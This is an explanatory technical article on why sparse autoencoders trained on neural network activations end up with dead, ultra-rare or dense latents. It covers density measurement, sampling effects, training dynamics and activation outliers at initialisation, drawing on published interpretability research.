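# Dense, ultra-rare and dead latents in sparse autoencoders

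## What does the activation density of a latent measure?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. The autoencoder approximates that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which can hold thousands or millions of them. Each dictionary entry is a latent, and it fires on a token when its weight there is above zero. A latent's activation density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. For most latents this fraction is very small. Some latents never fire, some fire about once in ten million tokens, and a few fire on a tenth to a half of all tokens.

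Researchers use sparse autoencoders because single neurons make poor units of explanation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. These directions overlap, but the overlap rarely matters if only a few features are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions from the activations alone.

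A dictionary entry learned by a sparse autoencoder may not match any feature the model represents, so the two need separate names. Early papers used "feature" for both. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the model's features.

### From activation vector to latents

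Write $x$ for an activation vector with $d$ entries and $M$ for the number of latents, where $M$ is larger than $d$. The autoencoder computes

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder first subtracts a fixed vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the input. It then computes each latent's pre-activation $z_i$ by taking the dot product of the result with the latent's encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and adding the latent's bias. The sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most pre-activations to zero, which gives the latent activations $f$. The decoder multiplies each $f_i$ by that latent's decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), sums the products and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back.

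Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, which on its own doesn't limit how many latents fire at once. With more latents than dimensions, a reconstruction that uses nearly all of them is easy to find but uninformative. Every design therefore adds some pressure towards sparsity, and three methods are common.

The oldest is the one Bricken and colleagues used, in which $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss includes an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between sparsity and faithful reconstruction. Because the penalty grows with the size of each activation, it shrinks activations that should be large as well as those that should be zero. An autoencoder could also halve the penalty without changing its output, by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every decoder vector.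 To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix the decoder vectors at length one, while *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) weights each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The experimenter therefore chooses the number of active latents directly, without a sparsity penalty.

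In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$. Pre-activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, regardless of how strongly they activate. This count has no useful gradient, so the method estimates one from pre-activations close to the threshold.

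The choice of activation rule changes what density measures. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and close to zero, sometimes slightly above, when the feature is absent. Under plain ReLU, every slightly positive value counts as a firing, so the latent fires more often than the feature occurs. Lowering the latent's bias removes the false firings but also reduces the true activations by the same amount. A separate threshold removes the false firings without changing the true activations. Under TopK, firing also depends on the other latents' pre-activations, so the same value can be among the k largest on one token but not on the next. The same dictionary direction can therefore have different densities in two autoencoders.

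### Reading a density histogram

The density of latent $i$ is $p_i = \Pr[f_i(x) > 0]$, and its estimate is the number of tokens on which the latent fired divided by the number of tokens checked. The density counts weak and strong firings equally, which can matter a good deal. For example, one latent in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, but only 25% of those where it is barely active and 98% of those where its activation exceeds 5.

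Densities span many powers of ten, so researchers plot them as a histogram on a logarithmic axis. The height of each bar is the number of latents in that density range, and each unit to the left is a tenfold drop in density. One dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* has two peaks, near $10^{-7}$ and near $10^{-5}$. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent at the left peak fires about once and a latent at the right peak about a hundred times. The paper calls the peak near $10^{-5}$ the "high density cluster", although that density is far below what later papers call dense. A latent that never fires in the sample has a density of zero, which has no logarithm, so the plot omits it unless it has a separate bar for such latents. The smallest nonzero density that can be measured in a sample of $N$ tokens is $1/N$.

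Adding up all the densities gives L0, the average number of latents active on one token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) > 0]\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i.$$

The average number of latents active per token (L0) equals the sum of the latents' densities, however strongly the latents depend on each other. If a dictionary has 16,384 latents, the smallest size in Gemma Scope, and an L0 of 80, the mean density is 80/16,384, or about 0.5%. If 20 of those latents each fire on 40% of tokens, they contribute 20 × 0.4 = 8 to the sum. About 0.1% of the dictionary then accounts for a tenth of L0, and the other 16,364 latents account for the remaining 72.

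L0 does not show whether this has happened. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a Google DeepMind write-up of March 2025, point out that a penalty on L0 is exactly proportional to the mean of the density histogram and does not depend on its spread. An autoencoder whose latents all fire at 0.5% and one that mixes very frequent latents with very rare ones can have the same L0 and therefore the same penalty. Dead latents cannot be detected from L0 either, since they add nothing to the sum. If half of the 16,384 latents were dead, an L0 of 80 would mean that the live half fired about twice as often on average.

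### Where the cut-offs lie

The labels "dead", "ultra-rare" and "dense" refer to ranges of activation density, and the boundaries between them are conventions. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues follow them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use nearly the same threshold, fewer than one firing per 10 million tokens. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, define a dead latent as one that never activates on any input. Any actual count covers only a finite number of inputs, though, and the worked value in their theory assumes 100,000 samples.

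A common threshold for ultra-rare latents is a density of 1 in 10,000. It comes from a replication by the researcher Neel Nanda that appears alongside *Towards Monosemanticity*. The threshold fitted his histogram but doesn't generalize well. Both peaks of the histogram above lie below it, including the right-hand one, where Bricken and colleagues found almost all the latents interpretable. A latent that works normally can also fall below the threshold just because the dictionary is large. If L0 stays at 80 while the dictionary grows from 16,384 latents to about a million, the mean density falls to roughly 0.8 in 10,000, so a latent of average density counts as ultra-rare. In the largest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues, with about 34 million latents and fewer than 300 active per token, the mean density is below 1 in 100,000.

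The cut-off for dense latents is more settled. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses a density above 0.1, as does its workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, whose title uses the other common name for these latents. A different cut-off can still change a comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU autoencoders had more latents above 10% than Gated autoencoders, a fourth design that uses a separate mechanism to decide which latents fire. When they counted latents above 1% instead, the Gated autoencoders had about as many, and considerably more at the less sparse settings. Latents above 10% were scarce in all the autoencoders, making up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000. That could still be more than 70 latents, which would together account for at least seven of the active latents on an average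 token.

### Why "dead" depends on the sample

A latent that never fires in a sample may still have a nonzero density. If tokens were independent, a latent of density $p$ would have a probability of $(1-p)^N$ of not firing on any of $N$ tokens, which is close to $e^{-pN}$ when $p$ is small. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 37% ($e^{-1}$) of latents with a density of 1 in 10 million would never fire and so would appear dead.

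| True density | Silent through 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Published sample sizes span the full range in this table, so two papers that each report "10% dead" may be describing quite different dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on synthetic data, counts dead latents over 1 million samples. Its sparsest autoencoders had a surplus of them, but these latents did fire occasionally, only far too rarely to be detected in a sample of that size. Counts can also be too low. Bricken and colleagues warn that some latents are effectively dead but aren't counted because they fire now and then.

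Real tokens are not independent, which makes a live latent more likely to look dead in a sample. A latent for a rare script or file format will fire many times in one document and then not again for thousands of documents. Suppose it fires in runs of ten and has a density of 1 in 10 million. A sample of 10 million tokens then contains a tenth of a run on average, and the chance that the latent never fires in it is about 90%, compared with 37% if the firings were independent. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of separate documents than to the number of tokens.

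But chance can't fully explain why latents are silent in a sample. In the 34-million-latent autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues, about 65% of latents were silent over 10 million tokens. If activity had been spread evenly over the dictionary, each latent would have fired up to about 90 times in that sample, and almost none would have been silent. The real distribution must be very uneven. A count over one sample can't determine how many of the silent latents had a density of exactly zero and how many were merely very rare.

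By the same arithmetic, a small density takes many tokens to estimate precisely. The relative error of the estimate is about one over the square root of the number of firings, so estimating a density to within 10% takes around a hundred firings. For a latent that fires on 1 in 10 million tokens, that means about a billion tokens.

### Density on which text?

A latent's density also depends on the corpus used to measure it. A latent that fired on every token of Arabic script and on nothing else would have a density of 0.13% on the training data of Bricken and colleagues. It would be dense on a corpus of Arabic newspapers and look dead on a carefully filtered English one. Similarly, a latent that is silent through 10 million tokens of web text may fire readily on source code or chat transcripts. Researchers do not always measure density on the text they trained on. Sun and colleagues trained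 their own TopK autoencoders on OpenWebText but computed the densities on C4, another web corpus.

Density also depends on which tokens are counted. Lieberum and colleagues leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, a latent that fired only on the start marker would have a density of about 0.1% if the count included the marker, and zero otherwise.

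The training corpus also affects activation densities by shaping which features the autoencoder learns. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that an autoencoder trained on broad text uses its fixed number of latents for frequent, generic patterns, and that training on medical text alone shifts them to medical features.

### Two ideals

Researchers are interested in these numbers because they expect every latent to be both used and sparse. A dictionary's memory and computation grow in proportion to its size, and dead latents take up both without representing anything. Simon and colleagues note that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% of them dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts. Latents should be sparse so that each activation gives specific information about the current token.

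A dead latent never fires, so it fails the first expectation and trivially meets the second. Bricken and colleagues accepted dead latents. Their ideal was a dictionary whose entries are "either meaningful features or completely dead", since a dead entry doesn't mislead anyone. Ultra-rare latents are more of a problem because they technically meet both expectations, yet Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of those in the leftmost cluster. Dense latents are constantly in use but not sparse, and their firing patterns alone seldom reveal what they are for. Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents often reflect directions the model relies on, while Smith and colleagues, who designed a penalty to suppress them, were unsure whether they should be removed.

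## Why do latents die during training?

When training on a language model begins, most latents usually fire on at least some tokens. Some of them stop firing later, and a latent that has stopped firing on every input rarely starts again, because gradient descent no longer changes its weights. (In some other models most latents are dead before the first step, which has a separate cause in the shape of the activations.)

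### No output, no gradient

Gradient descent changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would change the loss. Take latent $i$ with encoder vector $w_i$ and decoder vector $v_i$, trained with an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$. On one token, its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = g_i\,\sigma'(z_i)\,(x - b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = -2 f_i\,(x - \hat{x}), \qquad g_i = -2\,v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) + \lambda.$$

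Here $g_i$ is the change in the loss per unit of extra activation, and $\sigma'(z_i)$ is the slope of the sparsity rule, which is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't. On a token where the latent doesn't fire, $f_i$ and $\sigma'(z_i)$ are both zero, so both gradients are zero, as is the gradient on the latent's own bias. This happens to every latent on most tokens and does no harm as long as the latent fires on others. But if it fires on no token at all, its weights don't change. Even if activating the latent would greatly reduce the loss, making $g_i$ strongly negative, the gradient multiplies $g_i$ by zero.

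A two-dimensional example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero and there are two kinds of token, A with activation vector (1, 0) and B with (0, 0.5). One latent has (0.6, 0.8) as both its encoder and decoder vector, and a bias of −0.5. Its pre-activation is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 on A and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on B, so it fires weakly on A only. Let $\lambda$ be 1.6 and the learning rate 0.1, and take one training step on an A token where no other latent is active:

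- The remaining error is (0.94, −0.08), and its dot product with the decoder vector is 0.5, so $g = -1.0 + 1.6 = 0.6$. More activation would raise the loss, and the step therefore lowers it.
- The first entry of the encoder vector falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and the bias falls from −0.5 to −0.56.
- The pre-activation on A is now 0.54 − 0.56 = −0.02, and on B it is −0.16. The latent is dead.

The step that made the latent die also improved its decoder vector, turning it slightly towards A and raising its dot product with (1, 0) from 0.6 to about 0.61. If the vector had already pointed along (1, 0), the latent would have settled at a stable activation of 0.2 despite the penalty. But the decoder's gradient is proportional to $f_i$, so a weakly firing latent's direction changes slowly, while the penalty pushes weak activations down just as hard as strong ones.

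After that, only a change outside the latent can revive it. Moving the shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ to (−0.1, 0) would raise the pre-activation on A to 0.034, and the latent would fire again. In this example, though, the unexplained A and B tokens move the shared bias the other way, towards the average activation, which lowers the latent's pre-activation further. The encoder of Templeton and colleagues doesn't subtract a shared bias, so a dead latent's pre-activation on any given token is fixed, and only a token unlike all the earlier ones can make it fire.

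With TopK, a latent can also be dead because its positive pre-activations never rank among the $k$ largest. It can revive if the pre-activations of the live latents above it shrink. In an experiment on synthetic activations, Simon and colleagues separated this route from revival through the shared bias by freezing the bias. Latents with positive pre-activations still revived within about 200,000 steps, almost exactly as they did with a trainable bias, but those whose pre-activations were always negative stayed dead. The shrinking also pushed some live latents' pre-activations below zero on every input, so those latents died.

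JumpReLU is a partial exception to the zero-gradient argument. Its gradient estimate also covers pre-activations slightly below the threshold, so training can still lower the threshold of a latent that has only just stopped activating.

### A penalty that arrives too early

The numbers in the example follow from a general condition. Let $r$ be the part of the activation vector that the other latents leave unexplained, and let the decoder vector have length one. Setting $g_i$ to zero gives the activation at which the penalty and the reconstruction gain balance:

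$$f_i^* = v_i \cdot r - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

If the overlap $v_i \cdot r$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best activation on that token is zero, and training pushes the latent's activation towards zero. A latent needs to point fairly accurately at something in the data before its activation reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty, and at the start of training its direction is random.

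By default, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) rescales activations so that their average length is the square root of the number of dimensions, and uses a $\lambda$ of 5. If activations varied equally in all directions (they don't, but this gives a rough estimate), the overlap of a random direction with a token would typically be about 1 in size. With the full penalty from the first step, nearly every firing of a new latent would push it down, because the overlap would have to exceed 2.5 to prevent this, and it would do so on only about 1% of the tokens with positive overlap.

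Anthropic therefore starts $\lambda$ at zero and increases it linearly over the first 5% of training. In the two-dimensional example, lowering $\lambda$ from 1.6 to 0.4 changes $g$ from 0.6 to −0.6, and the same step then raises the activation on A from 0.1 to 0.22. With this recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, without any resampling, whereas the team's earlier setup often produced many dead latents in large dictionaries. The recipe also changed several other things, including the form of the penalty, and Anthropic had not tested each change separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gradual increase. However, *SynthSAEBench* also increased the penalty gradually for its L1 autoencoders, over the first third of training, and had no problem with dead latents.

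### Losing the competition for k places

TopK autoencoders have no penalty, but they still lose latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this as TopK's own failure mode, in which latents that stop being selected stop receiving gradient. Makhzani and Frey observed the problem long before these autoencoders were used on language models. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), they trained on images of handwritten digits with $k = 15$ and found that the algorithm assigned individual units to groups of images in the first few passes through the data, much as a clustering algorithm would. Later passes kept selecting and strengthening those units, and the rest never changed.

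Whether a latent survives can depend on chance early in training. When a latent is selected, it moves towards the tokens that selected it, which raises its pre-activation on similar tokens and makes it more likely to be selected there again. A latent whose pre-activations start slightly lower misses these updates, even if it would have made a better dictionary entry. Makhzani and Frey started with $k = 100$ so that all the units could train, then reduced it linearly to 15 over the first half of training. Reducing $k$ gradually is the TopK counterpart of gradually increasing a sparsity penalty.

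In a large dictionary, each latent is selected for few tokens, so it gets little training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures when they trained an autoencoder with about 2 million latents and $k = 32$ on GPT-2 small. At those settings, each token trains about one latent in 65,000. With their usual batch of 131,072 tokens, each latent fires an average of twice per batch, but selections are never spread evenly, so some latents fire less often.

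### Steps that overshoot

Large learning rates can kill a latent that has already found a good direction. Suppose the latent in the example now has (1, 0) as both its encoder and decoder vector and a bias of zero, so it fires on A with an activation of 1. The penalty is still 1.6 and the balance point 0.2. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the activation to 0.68, towards the balance point. A step with a learning rate of 0.4 takes the pre-activation past the balance point to −0.28, and the latent is then silent on both kinds of token. Later steps can correct an upward overshoot, but nothing corrects an overshoot below zero. A long run with large, noisy steps therefore tends to accumulate dead latents.

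There is fairly little direct evidence on how learning rates affect latent death. Simon and colleagues report that large learning rates or sparsity penalties can kill latents even in an autoencoder that starts with none dead, but they mainly analyze death at the start of training. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that the number of dead latents fell when they lowered an autoencoder's learning rate partway through training. They also found that the largest learning rate at which training converges is inversely proportional to the square root of the dictionary size. A rate that suits a small dictionary can therefore be too high for a larger one. For a dictionary sixteen times as large, the maximum rate is a quarter as high.

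### Larger dictionaries lose more latents

The best-known figures on dictionary size come from three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024 on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

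A dictionary 32 times as large ended up with about 11 times as many live latents. Anthropic had used essentially the same training method in smaller experiments a month earlier, where fewer than 1% of latents were dead, so introducing the penalty gradually did not solve the problem at this scale.

Part of the reason is probably that each latent in a larger dictionary gets less training. If L0 stays fixed, the average number of firings per latent is proportional to the number of training tokens divided by the number of latents, and training budgets grow more slowly than dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found that as the amount of computation increases, the best number of latents grows somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. In the GPT-4 experiments of Gao and colleagues, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.65.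 By that rule, a dictionary 32 times as large trains on about 9.5 times as many tokens, so the average latent fires only about 30% as many times during training. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero.

The share of latents that die doesn't depend only on the autoencoder's size. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that only 7% of the 16 million latents in its largest autoencoder were dead. That autoencoder was trained with an auxiliary loss for dead latents, and each encoder vector started parallel to its decoder vector.

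### Could the dead latents be surplus?

Latents may also die without any failure in training, because the dictionary has more latents than there is structure to learn. If a layer represented 3,000 features and the dictionary had 10,000 latents, a sparsity penalty that switched off most of the remaining 7,000 would be working as intended.

A shortage of structure is unlikely to be the full explanation for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The 4-million dictionary had about 1.5 million dead latents, yet the largest dictionary had four times as many live latents. Gao and colleagues also found that leaving latents dead made reconstruction substantially worse, which would not happen if the dead ones had nothing to contribute. Other results are ambiguous. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on a weather-forecasting network and found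 that, at the sparsest settings, a larger dictionary had no measurable effect on the validation loss. A shortage of structure would produce that result, but so would a failure to revive the extra latents, as the paper notes.

Synthetic data can separate the two, because its creators know how many features it contains. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known feature directions, with an average of 34 features active per sample. The features overlap, and some tend to occur together. Most also belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. Each feature's probability of firing is between about 0.05% and 40%. The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so there are always more features for a latent to learn.

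Latents can die even when an autoencoder has an auxiliary loss for reviving them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. At an L0 of 15, dead latents increased in BatchTopK autoencoders, which apply the $k$ limit as an average over a batch instead of to each sample. They increased even more in Matryoshka autoencoders, which use the same rule but also require the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents to reconstruct the input on their own. Both designs had the auxiliary loss, but an L0 of 15 is less than half the number of features active in the data, so the competition for places was severe. Matching Pursuit autoencoders had no dead latents at any setting. They select latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits the remaining error, so a latent does not have to outrank others that have already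 explained the same part of the input.

The "dead" latents that still fired occasionally can't have been detecting rare features, because even the rarest feature in this data occurs around 500 times in a million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the autoencoders had settled into poor local minima, solutions that small changes to the weights do not improve. The firing rate alone would make escape slow, since a latent that fires once per million samples gets only about 200 updates in a training run of 200 million. The benchmark assumes that features are straight directions and simplifies how they depend on each other, and nobody knows how closely its settings match a real language model. But it shows that latents can die while most of the features are still unlearned.

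*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) makes the most direct argument for the surplus reading, though in a much smaller setting. DuPlessie trained 24 small deep Q-networks to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman. A deep Q-network estimates how much future score each possible move will bring and picks the move with the highest estimate. DuPlessie then trained one TopK autoencoder per network, with 2,048 latents and $k = 50$, on a layer of 512 neurons. Over a sample of 2,500 games, roughly 70–85% of the latents never fired, and 17 of the 24 autoencoders had fewer live latents than the layer had neurons. Because $k$ is fixed, the live latents had to fire often, on about 8–16% of frames on average.

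The networks that played best tended to have a moderate number of live latents, while weaker ones tended to have very few or very many. Average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points, and a quadratic curve fitted to the 24 data points explained about a third of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.332$, $p = 0.015$). DuPlessie suggests that the autoencoders may be finding something like the true number of features needed for the game, and that more live latents would not help.

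That is possible in a network with under 880,000 parameters and nine moves to choose from, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. It leaves two thirds of the variation in scores unexplained, and a curve with a peak is easy to fit to 24 points. There is also no independent count of the features to compare with. Training used no resampling or auxiliary loss, so latents that were outcompeted early would have stayed dead whether or not the game contained more structure to represent. Even if the relationship holds for Ms. Pacman networks, applying it to language models would be risky, because they represent far more than a small game-playing network needs.

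One of DuPlessie's own examples counts against the surplus reading. Latent 63 in one autoencoder fires on 0.56% of frames, in two unrelated situations, when the player is heading for a power-up in the top-right corner and when the player has a chance to eat a ghost. It combines these two concepts even though well over a thousand latents in the same dictionary are dead. DuPlessie finds this puzzling because the autoencoder could have represented the concepts separately if that had been beneficial. The zero-gradient argument explains much of this, since a dead latent gets no gradient towards either concept, however much a separate latent would reduce the loss.

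## Why are most latents dead before training starts in some models?

In some models, most latents are dead before the first training step. Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings on the activations of many different networks. On GPT-2, a small language model, almost no latents were dead after training. On AlphaFold3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other molecules, 72% were dead. The share also varied within a single model. In ESM3, a language model for protein sequences, it ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Neither the settings nor the type of model can explain this variation, so the cause had to lie in the activations of each layer.

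Simon and colleagues found that about 98% of the latents in untrained autoencoders for AlphaFold3 were dead. Before counting them, they had suspected that unusually large activations were distorting the gradients and gradually breaking the training.

### A constant that outweighs the input

An autoencoder of this kind starts with random encoder vectors of length one and with all biases at zero, so the pre-activation of latent $i$ is just $w_i \cdot x$. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector over all inputs, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

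$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every input, while the signal depends on the input. If the shift is large and negative, no input can raise the pre-activation above zero, so the latent never fires. If the shift is large and positive, the pre-activation is above zero for every input.

Suppose one dimension has a value of about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder vector with an entry of +0.01 in that dimension shifts the pre-activation by +10. The other dimensions make the pre-activation vary with a standard deviation of only about 1, so it is practically always positive. With an entry of −0.01, it is practically always negative. With 768 dimensions, a typical entry of a random encoder vector has a magnitude of about 0.036, so most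 shifts are even larger. In a sample of 100,000 inputs, only about 9% of the latents would have pre-activations that are positive on some inputs and negative on others. The rest would divide equally between always positive and always negative.

Simon and colleagues call such dimensions activation outliers and measure their severity by

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of each dimension's standard deviation across inputs. The example has a $\gamma$ of about 36. In the layers they studied most closely, $\gamma$ was below 1 for GPT-2, about 8 for ESM3 and about 15 for AlphaFold3. Only the length of $\mu$ matters, so ten dimensions with a mean of 316 each do as much damage as one with a mean of 1,000.

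### How many latents start dead?

The share of latents that start dead follows from $\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, the projection of a random unit vector onto a fixed vector is approximately normal. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a single latent, the signal varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$.

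A latent with a negative shift still fires if the signal exceeds the size of the shift on at least one input. Among $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution, we expect one to exceed $C$ standard deviations, where

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

and $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26. A latent is then dead if its shift is below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$, and the share of latents with such a shift is

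$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-C\,\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}}{\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the same formula applies to AlphaFold3, with 384 dimensions, and to models with 4,096. At $\gamma = 1$, a latent starts dead only if its shift is at least 4.26 standard deviations below average, which happens to about one latent in 100,000. At $\gamma = 8$, the threshold is only 0.53 standard deviations below average, and about 30% of latents start dead. At $\gamma = 15$, about 39% do. The share can't exceed 50%, because half of the random encoder vectors point towards the mean.

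A TopK autoencoder loses many more, since a latent also has to rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ pre-activations on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal hardly changes their order, and nearly the same $k$ latents come out on top every time. To join them, a latent has to reach roughly the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed. That shift is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above average. The same argument, with this threshold in place of zero, gives

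$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 8$ the formula gives $\Phi(2.42 - 0.53) = \Phi(1.89)$, or about 97% of latents. This includes the 30% whose pre-activations are never positive, since those latents can't rank among the top 64 either. The other 67% have positive pre-activations on some inputs but are always outranked.

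| γ | Pre-activation never positive | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% |
| 30 | 44% | 98.9% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

The 3% in the first row is rough, because the TopK formula assumes that shifts dominate the ranking and closely matched the simulations only for $\gamma$ above about 3.

Sample size matters much less here than for rare latents. With 10 million inputs instead of 100,000, $C$ rises to about 5.2, and the share of never-positive latents at $\gamma = 8$ falls only from 30% to 26%. Most of these latents are so far below zero that more data won't make them fire.

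### From the formula to real layers

Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on synthetic activations, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. The share of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$, for dictionaries 10 to 100 times the input dimension and for $k$ from 5 to 100. Raising $\gamma$ by enlarging the mean had the same effect as raising it by shrinking the variation around the mean, which is good evidence that the dead share depends on the ratio itself.

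They then measured $\gamma$ and the initial dead share in 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the layers in the same order, was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Neither formula has a parameter fitted to this data. Layers of one model resemble each other, so these are fewer than 454 independent tests, but the relationship held within model families as well as between them.

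The result depends on rescaling every token's activation vector to the same length before measuring $\gamma$, as Simon and colleagues do. Otherwise a few very long vectors inflate $\|\sigma\|$ and hide the outliers. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, the correlation between $\gamma$ and death across layers is −0.61 without the rescaling, because the layers with the worst outliers also have the most uneven vector lengths. The rescaling is reasonable, since multiplying an activation vector by a positive number multiplies all its initial pre-activations by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

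The ReLU formula predicts too many deaths in some layers, mainly because real signals have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations, whereas the formula assumes 4.3. The formula treats a latent whose shift is 6 standard deviations below zero as dead, but in that layer a few extreme inputs make it fire. In ESM3 and a smaller protein model, layers with $\gamma$ between 5 and 15 had 5–15% fewer deaths by ReLU than predicted. The formula therefore works best as an upper bound, and it is close to the true figure where the tails are nearly normal.

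A high initial death rate doesn't always last. In the worst layer of GPT-2, 33% of latents were dead at the start, and in one layer of ModernBERT, another language model, 68% were. Simon and colleagues could still train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried. Those autoencoders had only 8,192 latents, so their results don't explain the millions of dead latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

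### Why training repairs so little

Subtracting the shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the input cancels the shift if the bias equals $\mu$, and training moves the bias toward $\mu$. On synthetic data, the problem disappeared quickly at low $\gamma$, but at a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

Outranked latents revive fairly quickly, as the frozen-bias experiment showed, but those with permanently negative pre-activations revive only as the bias moves toward the mean. At a $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias had covered 99% of the distance to the mean within about 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had covered about 90% at a $\gamma$ of 20, and only 50–70% at 30 or more.

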